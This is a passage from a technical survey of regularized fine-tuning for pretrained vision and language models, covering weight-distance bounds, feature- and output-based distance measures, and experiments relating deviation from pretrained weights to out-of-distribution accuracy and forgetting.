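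By 2025, much of the research on CLIP-like models had shifted from the weights to the training objective. *StarFT* (2025) lists several such methods. FLYP fine-tunes with the same image-text matching objective as pretraining, CaRot trains the network partly on its own outputs, and AutoFT searches for an objective using a small labelled set of OOD data, which the other methods in this section don't use. Weight averaging remains useful alongside these approaches. The FTP paper notes that FLYP got its best results when combined with WiSE-FT, a weight-averaging method that contributed most of the improvement.

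WiSE-FT is the natural first method to try when fine-tuning a CLIP transformer, because it needs no retraining and came within a point of the best OOD averages on ImageNet. It is a poor choice when the pretrained network can't yet do the task, or when accuracy collapses between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. SPD has the best published scores among methods that act during training, but most of the evidence for it comes from the group that invented it. In robot control, Huang and colleagues had to vary its strength across the network to get good results. None of these papers compares L2-SP, TPGM, FTP, SPD and WiSE-FT on one network with an equal search over learning rates and strengths.

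## What weight distance can and cannot say about features

Keeping weights close to their pretrained values θ0 is supposed to help because a network whose weights have moved only a little should compute nearly the same features as before, and those features should help it on shifted data. One can test the first claim mathematically, but whether the features help depends on the pretrained network and the task.

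### A bound for two layers

Take a pretrained network with two layers, f₀(x) = W₂φ(W₁x), where φ applies the ReLU function to each entry. The output of these layers can represent the features that a head receives. If fine-tuning adds U₁ to W₁ and U₂ to W₂, the output changes by

U₂φ((W₁ + U₁)x) + W₂[φ((W₁ + U₁)x) − φ(W₁x)]

The spectral norm of a matrix, written ‖W‖ here, is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLU never lengthens a vector or moves two vectors further apart. The change in the output therefore satisfies

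‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖ ≤ (‖U₂‖·‖W₁ + U₁‖ + ‖W₂‖·‖U₁‖)·‖x‖

Suppose each pretrained layer has a norm of 2 and the change to each layer has a norm of 0.1. The norm of W₁ + U₁ is then at most 2.1. For an input of length 1, the output moves by at most 0.1 × 2.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.41, while the pretrained output can be as long as 4.

The spectral norm of a matrix never exceeds its Euclidean norm, so capping the Euclidean deviation of the weights also limits how much the features can change. This bound holds for every input of a given norm, including inputs unlike the fine-tuning data, and it shrinks to zero as the deviations do, so small enough deviations preserve the features.

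### The Lipschitz argument for FTP

In the FTP paper, Tian and colleagues make a related argument about the difference function, Δh(x) = h(x) − h₀(x), where h(x) is the fine-tuned features and h₀(x) the pretrained ones. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in input that caused it. If the pretrained network has constant L₀ and the difference function has constant L_d, the fine-tuned network's constant is at most L₀ + L_d. A small L_d therefore means the fine-tuned features are hardly more sensitive to small changes in the input than the pretrained ones.

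For a single linear layer, Δh(x) is Ux plus any change in the bias, so L_d is the norm of U. If we measure both inputs and features by their largest absolute entry, this is the MARS norm, so FTP's cap on it directly limits L_d.

But a small L_d doesn't guarantee that the features stay the same. Adding 5 to every feature leaves L_d at zero, because every input's features change by the same amount. Low sensitivity also doesn't imply accuracy, since a network that computes the same features for every image has a Lipschitz constant of zero.

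The argument also doesn't apply to ReLU layers. Suppose fine-tuning turns relu(x) into relu(x − 0.01). The output never changes by more than 0.01, but between x = 0 and x = 0.01 the difference grows as fast as x does. L_d is therefore 1, and it would still be 1 for a shift of 0.0001. The two-layer bound avoids this problem because it limits the size of the difference rather than its slope.

For a whole network, Tian and colleagues multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers. They acknowledge that the resulting bound is not tight.

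### How the bounds loosen with depth

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, apply the two-layer reasoning repeatedly to a ReLU network with d layers. If no layer changes by more than 1/d of its own norm, then

‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖ ≤ e·‖x‖·(Π_i ‖W_i‖)·Σ_i ‖U_i‖/‖W_i‖

where e is about 2.718. With 20 layers of norm 2, the product is about a million. If each layer changes by 1%, the bound allows the output to move by about 570,000 times the length of the input. If the layers had a norm of 1, the same relative changes would give a limit of 0.54 times that length.

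The product is usually a large overestimate. The output doubles at every layer only if each layer's input points exactly in the direction that the layer stretches most and ReLU removes none of the result.

Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, compare the change in the output with the size of the original output instead. Their bound contains the factor

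Π_i (1 + ‖U_i‖/‖W_i‖) − 1

where the norms are Euclidean. The table shows this factor when every layer changes by the same percentage.

| Number of layers | 1% change per layer | 10% change per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 21% |
| 16 | 17% | 359% |
| 50 | 64% | 11,639% |

To keep the factor below 10% in a 50-layer network, no layer could change by more than about 0.2%. This is a best case, because the full bound has another factor that grows exponentially with depth unless each matrix stretches all directions about equally. The theorem also excludes plain ReLU, which can set its whole input to zero.

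Some of this growth occurs in real networks, not just in the proof. Bernstein and colleagues trained networks with 2 and 16 layers to recognize handwritten digits, then moved each layer's weights along their gradient by increasing fractions of the weights' norm. The loss and gradient changed roughly exponentially with that fraction in the 16-layer network, but the 2-layer network was much less sensitive. They didn't measure features, but the result suggests that the same relative cap per layer can permit much larger changes in a deep network than in a shallow one.

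### Equal distances with unequal effects

A network that only multiplies its input by two numbers, a = 10 and b = 0.1, returns its input unchanged. Raising a by 0.1 increases the output by 1%, while raising b by 0.1 doubles it. L2-SP gives both changes the same penalty. Measuring each layer's deviation relative to its norm would distinguish them.

Within a single layer, the effect of an update also depends on the data. If an update U changes a linear layer's features by Ux, the average squared change is

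E‖Ux‖² = tr(UΣUᵀ)

where Σ = E[xxᵀ] is the covariance matrix of the inputs, if their mean is zero, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Suppose the layer computes one feature from two uncorrelated inputs with variances of 100 and 0.01. The updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1, but they change the squared feature by 100 and 0.01 on average. A Euclidean cap that allows one also allows the other, although their effects differ by a factor of 10,000.

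*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) raises a similar objection to theories that perturb all weights equally, because some directions, and some structures such as convolutional filters, affect a network's predictions much more than others.

The optimizer influences which of these updates occurs. For a linear layer with squared error, the average gradient is proportional to (W − W*)Σ, where W* is the best weight matrix. If both weights have equal errors, SGD therefore initially moves the weight on the high-variance input 10,000 times as fast as the other. Adam largely evens out these speeds. So networks fine-tuned with SGD and Adam could end up equally far from θ0 even though their features changed by very different amounts.

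### Large distances that leave the function unchanged

A large deviation doesn't prove that the network's outputs have changed either. A ReLU unit with input weight u and output weight v computes v·relu(ux). Multiplying u by a positive number λ and dividing v by λ gives the same output for every input. If u and v are both 1 and λ is 10, the new weights are 10 and 0.1. Their Euclidean distance from the old weights is about 9.04, and it grows without limit as λ increases.

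*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) similarly argues that the curvature of the loss depends on how a function is parameterized. Comparing features at this hidden unit wouldn't remove the ambiguity, because the rescaling makes the unit's value ten times as large, even though the next layer cancels the change.

*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that scaling weights before batch normalization doesn't even require a compensating change. If the pretrained weights of such a layer have a Euclidean norm of 30, doubling them moves them 30 away from their pretrained values without changing the normalized output. A cap of 2 on that distance would forbid this change.

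Reordering hidden units also changes the weights without changing the function. In the network relu(x) − relu(−x) from the discussion of WiSE-FT, swapping the two units changes all four weights by 2, so the distance is √16 = 4.

Reordering matters less when training starts at θ0. Let c be the distance from θ0 to its nearest reordered copy. If fine-tuning has moved the weights by less than c/2, they are still closer to θ0 than to any such copy, by the triangle inequality. In the two-unit network, this holds for any deviation below 2. Swapping units would also not reduce the loss, which would be the same afterward and usually higher along the way.

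Networks that start from different random weights have no common order of units, so the distance between their weights is of little use for comparing their functions. In *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) started an image network from three sets of random weights. These weights were far apart but computed almost the same function.

Starting at θ0 also limits rescaling, at least under plain gradient descent with very small steps. For each ReLU unit, the squared length of its input weights minus that of its output weights then stays constant, so the input and output weights can't drift from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1). Weight decay shrinks this difference toward zero, and could slowly turn a pretrained pair of (10, 0.1) into (1, 1) while the task gradient keeps their product at 1. L2-SP would resist this change even though the network's predictions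 stay the same.

Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, propose a distance that rescaling does not change. They multiply the weights along each path from an input to an output, and the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two networks' products. The total change in the outputs is at most this distance multiplied by the larger of 1 and the input's largest absolute entry. For the single unit, moving the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) gives a distance of 0, and moving them from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) gives 0.21, which is exactly how much the output changes for an input of 1.

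This path distance is hard to use in fine-tuning. The bound holds only if no weight changes sign, and fine-tuning can easily flip the sign of weights that start near zero. The bound also excludes attention, which vision transformers depend on. Computing the distance takes little compute when every weight shrinks toward zero or stays put, as in pruning, but fine-tuning moves weights in both directions. Removing the effect of rescaling would also solve only part of the problem. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) notes that rescaling is only one of the ways different weights can produce the same function.

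### Measuring the change on data

One can avoid these ambiguities by comparing what the networks compute. Benjamin and colleagues define the distance between two functions as the square root of

E‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖²

where the average is over a chosen distribution of inputs. They estimate it by running both networks on the same examples, and found that a few hundred examples usually gave an estimate within a few percent. Rescaling, reordering and scaling before normalization all leave this distance at zero. In their measurements on networks during training, weight distance tracked it only some of the time.

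Benjamin and colleagues also used this distance as a penalty in lifelong learning. A network learned eight versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the image pixels in a different order, while the penalty kept its outputs on 1,024 stored examples close to their earlier values. The penalty preserved accuracy on the first task better than either elastic weight consolidation or retraining on the same stored examples. Synaptic Intelligence, which weights each parameter's movement by its past contribution to the loss, did better still.

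The Fisher-weighted distance, which elastic weight consolidation uses in a simplified form, approximates a distance between functions. If Δ is a small change in the weights, the KL divergence between the old and new output probabilities, a standard measure of how much they differ, is about

½ΔᵀFΔ

where F is the Fisher information matrix. For the linear layer with squared error, F is the covariance matrix Σ. The updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) therefore get distances of 50 and 0.005, half the average squared change in the feature.

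Elastic weight consolidation keeps only the diagonal of F, which discards information about how weights act together. In the earlier ReLU example with u = v = 1, moving the weights to (1.1, 1.1) changes the output for an input of 1 from 1 to 1.21, while moving them to (1.1, 0.9) changes it only to 0.99. With squared error and positive inputs whose average square is 1, the full Fisher distance is 0.02 for the first move and 0 for the second, but the diagonal version gives 0.01 for both. Either version is reliable only for small changes, because F describes the network at θ0.

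Comparing outputs requires both networks to have the same classes, which is rarely the case when fine-tuning replaces the head. Comparing features doesn't. A simple feature penalty on n images is

(α/2n) Σ_i ‖g(x_i) − g₀(x_i)‖²

where g and g₀ are the current and pretrained features. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *DELTA*, use a more selective penalty, which compares feature maps from the outer layers and uses an attention mechanism, trained with labels, to select the maps that matter. According to Tian and colleagues, DELTA needs more memory and computation than a weight penalty because every image has to pass through both networks.

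Another option is to keep the old head and preserve its outputs on the new images, as Li and Hoiem did in 2017 for lifelong learning. According to the L2-SP paper, Li and Hoiem also tried preserving the weights instead, but did not get interesting results.

### Inputs missing from the fine-tuning data

Weight distance has the advantage that it needs no data and limits how much the features can change on every input, however loosely. A feature penalty constrains the network only on the images used to compute it. In the covariance example, the update (0, 1) produces a mean squared change in the feature of only 0.01, so a penalty computed on those data hardly restrains it. But if the second input has a variance of 100 in sketches, the same update produces a mean squared change of 100 on them. L2-SP penalizes the update equally in both cases.

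The problem is worse when an input never varies in the fine-tuning data. Suppose a feature is x₁ + x₂, and x₂ is zero in every fine-tuning photograph. Changing the weight on x₂ from 1 to 0 doesn't change the feature for any photograph, so the penalty on feature changes is exactly zero. But for a sketch with inputs (0, 1), the feature falls from 1 to 0. Plain gradient descent wouldn't make this change, but ordinary weight decay would.

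Real networks also seem to have this kind of freedom. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) examined small networks trained on images of handwritten digits. Their outputs on such images weren't enough to determine the weights, even when the weights were already known approximately. Outputs on random inputs could determine them, apart from symmetries such as rescaling. Two networks can therefore have the same outputs on all the digit images but different outputs on other inputs.

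A feature penalty needs no labels, so one could compute it on unlabelled images from many sources, provided they resemble the shifted data. The two kinds of distance can also be combined. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) does this for wide networks with two terms. One measures how far training has moved the predictions on the training set. The other measures the Euclidean distance from a reference point among all the weights that give those same predictions, so it constrains the weights where the training data do not.

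### Preserved features and useful features

Even perfect preservation of the features doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. Let v be the head after fine-tuning, g(x) and g₀(x) the fine-tuned and pretrained features of a shifted input, and y its correct output. The error then satisfies

|v·g(x) − y| ≤ |v·g₀(x) − y| + ‖v‖·‖g(x) − g₀(x)‖

A bound on the change in features limits only the last term. The other term, the error that the new head would make with the pretrained features, can be large for two reasons.

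The head may have adapted to changes in the features of other inputs. In Kumar and colleagues' two-layer example, the feature of the shifted input (0, 1) doesn't change, so the last term is zero, but the head still ends at 1.25 instead of 2. A feature penalty on the training inputs would help even without shifted data, because it would keep the training features at their old scale and let the head reach 2.

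The pretrained features may also not suit the shifted data. The same reasoning shows that the error is at least |v·g₀(x) − y| − ‖v‖·‖g(x) − g₀(x)‖. If the head's error with the pretrained features is 5 and the last term is at most 1, the actual error is between 4 and 6, so keeping the features close prevents a good prediction as well as a much worse one.

Linear probing leaves the features unchanged, but its results on shifted data vary widely. It beat vanilla fine-tuning on the distant ImageNet test sets with a CLIP transformer, but did much worse on DomainNet with a CLIP ResNet-50.

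## What experiments show about distance, features and robustness

Regularizing weights toward their pretrained values could raise accuracy on shifted data by preserving features or in some other way, such as by reducing overfitting. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment has to measure how far the weights moved, how much the features changed, and how much accuracy changed in the same network. Few experiments do this, and most of those test whether the network can still perform other tasks, not how accurate it is on shifted data for the new task.

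### What L2-SP preserved in 2018

Li and colleagues tested how well their fine-tuned networks still performed their pretraining task. They replaced the new head with the original classification layer, without any retraining. Before fine-tuning, the networks scored 54.7% on Places 365 and 76.7% on ImageNet. The table shows how many percentage points they lost.

| Fine-tuned on | Pretraining task | Weight decay | L2-SP | L2-SP-Fisher |
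|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Indoors 67 | Places 365 | 24.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Stanford Dogs 120 | ImageNet | 14.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Caltech 256, 30 per class | ImageNet | 15.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Caltech 256, 60 per class | ImageNet | 16.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

After fine-tuning on indoor scenes, accuracy on the pretraining dataset, Places 365, was 30.6% with weight decay and 49.4% with L2-SP. L2-SP was also more accurate on the new tasks.

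The old head works only if each feature keeps its former role and scale. If fine-tuning merely swapped two features, the old head would fail but a refitted one would do as well as before, so the drops may overstate how much information the networks lost. The comparison also lacks a network fine-tuned without a penalty, so weight decay, rather than the new task, may have caused some of the 24.1 points.

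Li and colleagues also compared the activations of individual units before and after fine-tuning on Stanford Dogs. For each unit, they computed R², the share of the variation in its new activations that its old activations predict. With a straight-line fit, this is the squared correlation. For example, if a unit's activations on three images change from 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 4 and 6, R² is 1. If they change to 2, 6 and 4 instead, R² is 0.25.

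With L2-SP, R² was very close to 1 in the first layers and fell gradually to about 0.6 in the deepest ones. With weight decay, the features had already changed substantially in the first layers, and R² fell much lower in the deepest ones. L2-SP therefore kept the features recognizable, but the pretrained activations still left about 40% of the variation in the deepest units unexplained.

R² can miss harmful changes. In Kumar and colleagues' two-layer example, fine-tuning multiplies the feature by 1.60 on every training input. R² between the old and new values on the training data is therefore 1, even though this scaling causes the error on shifted inputs.

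Comparing units one by one can also exaggerate harmless changes. If two uncorrelated units a and b with equal variance become a + b and a − b, each new unit has an R² of only 0.5 with its predecessor, but a linear head can recover both originals exactly. Li and colleagues note that this kind of matching makes sense only if few units have exchanged roles.

### Equal distances with different OOD accuracy

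The SPD paper has the most direct test of whether weight distance predicts robustness. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP vision transformer on DomainNet clipart, using 12 strengths each of L2-SP and SPD, including zero. They tested each network on photographs, sketches, paintings and quickdraw. The table shows some of the runs.

| Method | Strength | Deviation | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
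| No pull toward θ0 | 0 | 0.59 | 79.9 | 41.3 |
| L2-SP | 0.0001 | 0.53 | 79.8 | 41.3 |
| L2-SP | 0.0006 | 0.39 | 79.3 | 41.8 |
| L2-SP | 0.001 | 0.34 | 78.9 | 41.1 |
| L2-SP | 0.01 | 0.14 | 69.7 | 37.2 |
| L2-SP | 0.1 | 0.03 | 27.3 | 14.9 |
| SPD | 0.5 | 0.48 | 79.9 | 41.8 |
| SPD | 0.9 | 0.42 | 79.6 | 44.2 |
| SPD | 1.5 | 0.34 | 80.7 | 45.3 |
| SPD | 2.1 | 0.31 | 81.2 | 45.7 |

Across the SPD runs, deviation and OOD accuracy correlate at −0.96, which Tian and colleagues present as evidence that staying close to the pretrained weights improves robustness. Across the L2-SP runs, the correlation is +0.66. Under L2-SP, reducing the deviation from 0.59 to 0.34 left OOD accuracy almost unchanged, and reducing it further lowered accuracy.

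At a deviation of 0.34, L2-SP has 41.1% OOD accuracy and SPD has 45.3%, so the total distance from θ0 doesn't determine OOD accuracy. Part of this gap may be because SPD fits the task better, since it also leads by 1.8 points on ID data.

Two other runs are better matched. L2-SP with a strength of 0.0006 has a deviation of 0.39 and an ID accuracy of 79.3%, and SPD with a strength of 0.9 has a deviation of 0.42 and an ID accuracy of 79.6%. SPD's OOD accuracy is still 2.4 points higher, although its weights moved slightly further. The paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated runs, but the three weakest L2-SP penalties, which should have almost no effect, gave OOD accuracies between 40.6% and 41.7%. Differences of about a point could therefore be noise, but a difference of 2.4 points probably isn't.

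The two methods may have moved different layers, or moved them in different directions. Two layers with deviations of 3 and 4 have a total L2 deviation of 5, and so do two layers with deviations of 0 and 5. Because SPD mostly removes outward movement that the current gradient opposes, it may keep more of the helpful movement for the same total deviation. Tian and colleagues published only the total deviation of each network, so their results can't confirm this.

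With the strongest L2-SP penalty, the network recognized just 27.3% of the clipart, even though the weights moved by only 0.03 and the CLIP features should have been nearly intact. A poorly trained head is a more likely cause than damaged features. The penalty may have held the head near its initial values too, or the learning rate of 0.00002 may have been too low to train it. That run is therefore weak evidence on whether small deviations help under shift.

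### Other causes that change with distance

A strong correlation within one method doesn't show that a smaller deviation caused the higher OOD accuracy. In the SPD sweep, the strength λ controls both. λ itself correlates with OOD accuracy at +0.97, so deviation predicts accuracy no better than λ does. Anything else that changes steadily with λ, such as how much gradient noise the weights absorb, would show a similar correlation.

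ID accuracy also rose over that sweep, from 79.9% without SPD to 81.2% at the strongest setting, while OOD accuracy rose by 4.3 points. Some of the OOD gain may therefore come from better training overall rather than from protection against distribution shifts.

Training length is another possible cause. Tian and colleagues trained for 30 epochs in the sweep but for 60 in their experiments on all six DomainNet domains, with otherwise the same listed settings. Averaging the longer clipart runs over the sweep's four test domains allows a rough comparison:

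| Method | Epochs | Deviation | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull toward θ0 | 30 | 0.59 | 79.9 | 41.3 |
| No pull toward θ0 | 60 | 0.83 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| SPD, strength 0.9 | 30 | 0.42 | 79.6 | 44.2 |
| SPD, strength 1.1 | 30 | 0.36 | 79.9 | 44.0 |
| SPD, strength 1 | 60 | 0.40 | 81.4 | 43.9 |

Without SPD, doubling the training time moved the weights 40% further from their pretrained values and lowered OOD accuracy by 2.5 points, while ID accuracy stayed the same. Deviation would have been a useful warning sign here, since ID accuracy didn't reveal the OOD drop. With SPD, the longer run had about the same deviation and OOD accuracy as the shorter ones.

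This fits the idea that distance is harmful, but the network also had twice as many chances to memorize its training images. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, by contrast, OOD accuracy on DomainNet levelled off instead of falling.

The learning rate can create a similar correlation between distance and accuracy. Larger steps usually move the weights further, but they also make training noisier and can lead to a different solution. Across runs with different learning rates, distance would therefore predict accuracy even if only the noise mattered. Tuning the learning rate separately for each method also confounds the comparison, because the methods then differ in more than their penalty.

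Comparing only runs with similar ID accuracy removes one of these confounds. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP vision transformers on four datasets with four learning rates and three random seeds, and measured how much of their zero-shot ability they retained. Among the runs on the textures dataset DTD that came within two points of the best validation accuracy, choosing by weight change gave a run with 23.0% retention, although another had 86.2%.

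The paper recommends ranking runs by how far their image embeddings drift or by centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA uses the features of a set of images to calculate how similar each pair of images is in the pretrained network and in the fine-tuned one, then compares the two tables of similarities. Rotating all the features together, or multiplying them all by the same constant, doesn't change the result, so CKA avoids the problem that R² has with a + b and a − b. The paper computes CKA after the first epoch on a few hundred unlabelled images from the new task.

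The paper acknowledges that all these findings are correlational. Moving the fine-tuned weights back toward the pretrained ones restored retention, but this reverses the changes in weights, features and outputs together, so it can't show which change caused the forgetting. The results also come from a single family of networks trained for only six epochs.

### Penalizing feature change instead of weight change

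Experimenters can also penalize changes in the features directly. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) compared L2-SP with LDIFS, their penalty on the squared distance between the current and pretrained features. LDIFS needs only the fine-tuning images, and it combines features from several layers into one vector rather than using only the last layer's.

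They fine-tuned a CLIP vision transformer separately on ten image tasks, including car models, textures, satellite images, traffic signs, house numbers and ImageNet. To measure forgetting, they compared linear-probe accuracy on each of the other tasks before and after fine-tuning. Unlike the 2018 test with the original head, this one ignores changes that a new linear head can undo.

The table shows their results averaged over the ten fine-tuning tasks. The head started either from CLIP's zero-shot classifier or from linear probing. "Change elsewhere" is the average change in accuracy on the other tasks, in points.

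| Method | Zero-shot start, accuracy on new task | Zero-shot start, change elsewhere | Probed start, accuracy on new task | Probed start, change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 91.9 | −4.4 | 91.6 | −2.6 |
| L2-SP | 90.8 | −1.6 | 90.7 | +0.3 |
| LDIFS | 92.0 | +0.5 | 91.7 | +0.9 |

L2-SP prevented much of the forgetting but lost about a point of accuracy on the new task. LDIFS prevented more forgetting without losing accuracy. Changing the L2-SP strength would probably not close this gap, because weakening the penalty enough to restore that accuracy would allow more forgetting. However, with the probed start, L2-SP preserved performance on other tasks slightly better than LDIFS after fine-tuning on cars and on CIFAR-100.

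Mukhoti and colleagues also tracked how far the weights and features moved from their pretrained values during training. LDIFS let the weights move further than L2-SP did, but kept the features closer. The comparison is clearest on the satellite-image dataset EuroSAT, where the two methods were almost equally accurate. With a probed head, L2-SP reached 98.20% and LDIFS reached 98.22%, but accuracy on other tasks fell by 0.85 points with L2-SP and rose by 1.32 with LDIFS, even though LDIFS had moved the weights further.

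Weight distance was still informative in broader comparisons, where models trained without a penalty moved furthest in both weights and features and generally forgot the most. Mukhoti and colleagues describe a strong correlation between feature distance and forgetting, but they base this on plots for a handful of methods and give no coefficient. Most of the pattern could come from the large difference between penalized and unpenalized training.

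After training with a feature penalty on satellite images alone, the network's features for everyday objects in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and for traffic signs also stayed close to their pretrained values, even though such a penalty can in theory leave the network free to change on inputs unlike the fine-tuning data. These are all photographs, so the result may not extend to sketches or drawings.

Penalizing only the last layer's features worked much less well. This is likely because many settings of the earlier layers can produce nearly the same final features on satellite images but different features on other images. Constraining the intermediate layers as well rules out many of these settings.

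Mukhoti and colleagues also compared LDIFS with L2-SP on nine other networks fine-tuned on ImageNet, including a CLIP ResNet-50 and vision transformers pretrained without text. When fine-tuning started from a linear-probed head, LDIFS had higher ImageNet accuracy and less forgetting than L2-SP on all nine. For the ResNet-50, accuracy on other tasks fell by an average of 0.1 points with LDIFS and 1.5 points with L2-SP.

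These experiments changed the penalty and compared the results, so they are better evidence about features than a correlation is. But they measured performance on other tasks, and features that still separate traffic signs don't necessarily help a clipart classifier recognize photographs. Its accuracy on photographs also depends on what its head learned.

### Predicting forgetting from changes in outputs

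*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares how well measures of change in weights, activations and outputs predict forgetting. The researchers wanted to explain why language models forget less after reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model's own successful answers, than after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to reproduce given answers.

Much of their analysis uses a small three-layer network. They pretrained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only on the digits and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing. The digit task was to identify whether a digit was even or odd. For an even digit, the network could answer with any of the five even labels, so many different sets of outputs were correct. They ran five training procedures, each with about 500 runs and checkpoints at different learning rates and training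 lengths.

They then fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each measure. R² in the table is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

| What changed | Measure | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Forward KL divergence | 0.96 |
| Outputs | Reverse KL divergence | 0.93 |
| Outputs | Total variation | 0.80 |
| Outputs | Euclidean distance | 0.56 |
| Weights | Fisher-weighted distance | 0.58 |
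| Weights | Spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights | Sum of absolute differences | 0.34 |
| Activations | Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
| Activations | Sum of absolute differences | 0.52 |

Weight change was a mediocre predictor of forgetting, since some networks changed a lot without forgetting and others forgot after small changes. Activation change was no better, which weakens the case for simply measuring features instead of weights. The formula mattered as much as the quantity measured, since the Euclidean distance between outputs did no better than the best weight measures. The table omits the plain Euclidean weight distance that L2-SP and SPD use.

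Forward KL divergence measures how far the new output probabilities p depart from the old ones p₀:

Σ_k p₀(k) log(p₀(k)/p(k))

The KL divergence from the pretrained network's predictions to the fine-tuned network's grows large when the fine-tuned network gives very little probability to labels that the pretrained one considered likely. Suppose that, for some even digit, the pretrained network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.2. Two fine-tuned networks can both always be right about parity and still have different divergences. One that keeps these probabilities has a divergence of 0, while one that gives 0.96 to the label 0 and 0.01 to each of the other four has a divergence of about 2.08.

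Shenfeld and colleagues computed this divergence only on inputs from the new task, which makes it practical when nobody can list all the old tasks. But the measure may work better in the small network than in others, because both tasks use the same ten outputs. Training the network to label every even digit 0 could also push pictures of clothing toward that output.

They also tested the idea by changing the SFT labels. For each digit, they calculated the correct distribution over answers that was closest to the pretrained network's own, and generated labels from it. The resulting networks forgot less than those trained with RL. This is good evidence that the choice of correct answers matters, but it doesn't show that the outputs are the cause, because labels close to the network's existing answers probably also require smaller changes to its weights and features.

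In the main experiments, forward KL predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71 in a three-billion-weight Qwen model trained on maths, science questions and tool use. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the features of RL and SFT models that had similar accuracy on the new task, using a variant of CKA based only on each text's nearest neighbours. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT. The models that forgot less therefore kept more of the geometry of their features, even though raw activation distances had predicted forgetting poorly in the small network. This difference may arise because rotations and changes of scale affect raw distances but not the CKA variant.

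Later tests on language models found weaker links between KL divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that RL produces smaller divergences and less forgetting than SFT. But across all its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variation. Each divergence was estimated from 100 examples, and noise in the estimates may have weakened the correlation.

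*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on BioASQ, a biomedical question set. Each correlation is based on only six results, which are too few to refute the original claim but enough to cast doubt on whether it holds generally.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for such failures. It proves that the KL divergence on an old task's inputs bounds the loss of performance on that task. Regularizing on data from the new task can prevent forgetting only if the two tasks' inputs are similar enough.

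Researchers still sometimes cite weight distance as evidence of preserved knowledge. *RAFT* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method for language models, reports a mean relative weight distance of 0.0458, compared with 0.0524 for standard SFT. It links the smaller distance to better scores on general tests, but acknowledges that distance isn't the only factor. Comparing two methods can't establish a relationship, and the 12.6% difference is small. In the DomainNet sweep, L2-SP reduced the deviation by about the same proportion, from 0.59 to 0.53, without changing OOD accuracy.

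### Separating weight distance from feature change

Each published comparison lacks one necessary control. The EuroSAT networks match in ID accuracy and differ in feature change, but their weights also moved by different amounts. Two runs in the DomainNet sweep are well matched in deviation and ID accuracy, but nobody reported how much their features changed.

A suitable experiment would hold weight distance and ID accuracy constant while varying the change in features. With a CLIP transformer and DomainNet clipart, it could work as follows:

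1. Fine-tune every network from the same weights, with the same optimizer, learning rate and number of steps. After each step, project every layer onto a ball around its pretrained weights, using the same set of radii for all networks. The radii should be small enough that every layer ends at its limit.
2. In one group, add a penalty on feature change, computed on unlabelled images that come from neither the fine-tuning nor the test domains. In a second group, reward feature change on the same images slightly. Leave a third group without either term.
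3. Adjust the strength of these terms on clipart validation data until the groups have the same ID accuracy, and repeat each setting with several random seeds.
4. Measure feature change on the shifted test images, with both Euclidean distance and CKA, and compare OOD accuracy.

If every layer's deviation is matched, not just the total, differences between layers can't explain the result. The number of steps must also be fixed, because training length would vary again if each network stopped at a target accuracy.

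If the networks with less feature change had higher OOD accuracy, feature preservation would matter beyond weight distance. If all the groups had the same OOD accuracy despite different features, the benefit of a distance limit would have to come from something other than feature preservation, such as reduced overfitting. If the experiment couldn't produce networks with different enough features at the same distance and ID accuracy, weight distance would be a better proxy for feature change within that range of distances than the theory suggests.

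Another measurement would show whether poor accuracy on shifted domains comes from the features or the head. After training, the experimenters could freeze each network, fit a new head on labelled images from half of each shifted domain, and test it on the other half. If the original head had learned to rely on plain backgrounds, which are common in clipart and rare in photographs, it would do badly on photographs even if every pretrained feature had survived, but the new head would do well. If the new head did worse than one fitted to the pretrained features, fine-tuning would have damaged the features.
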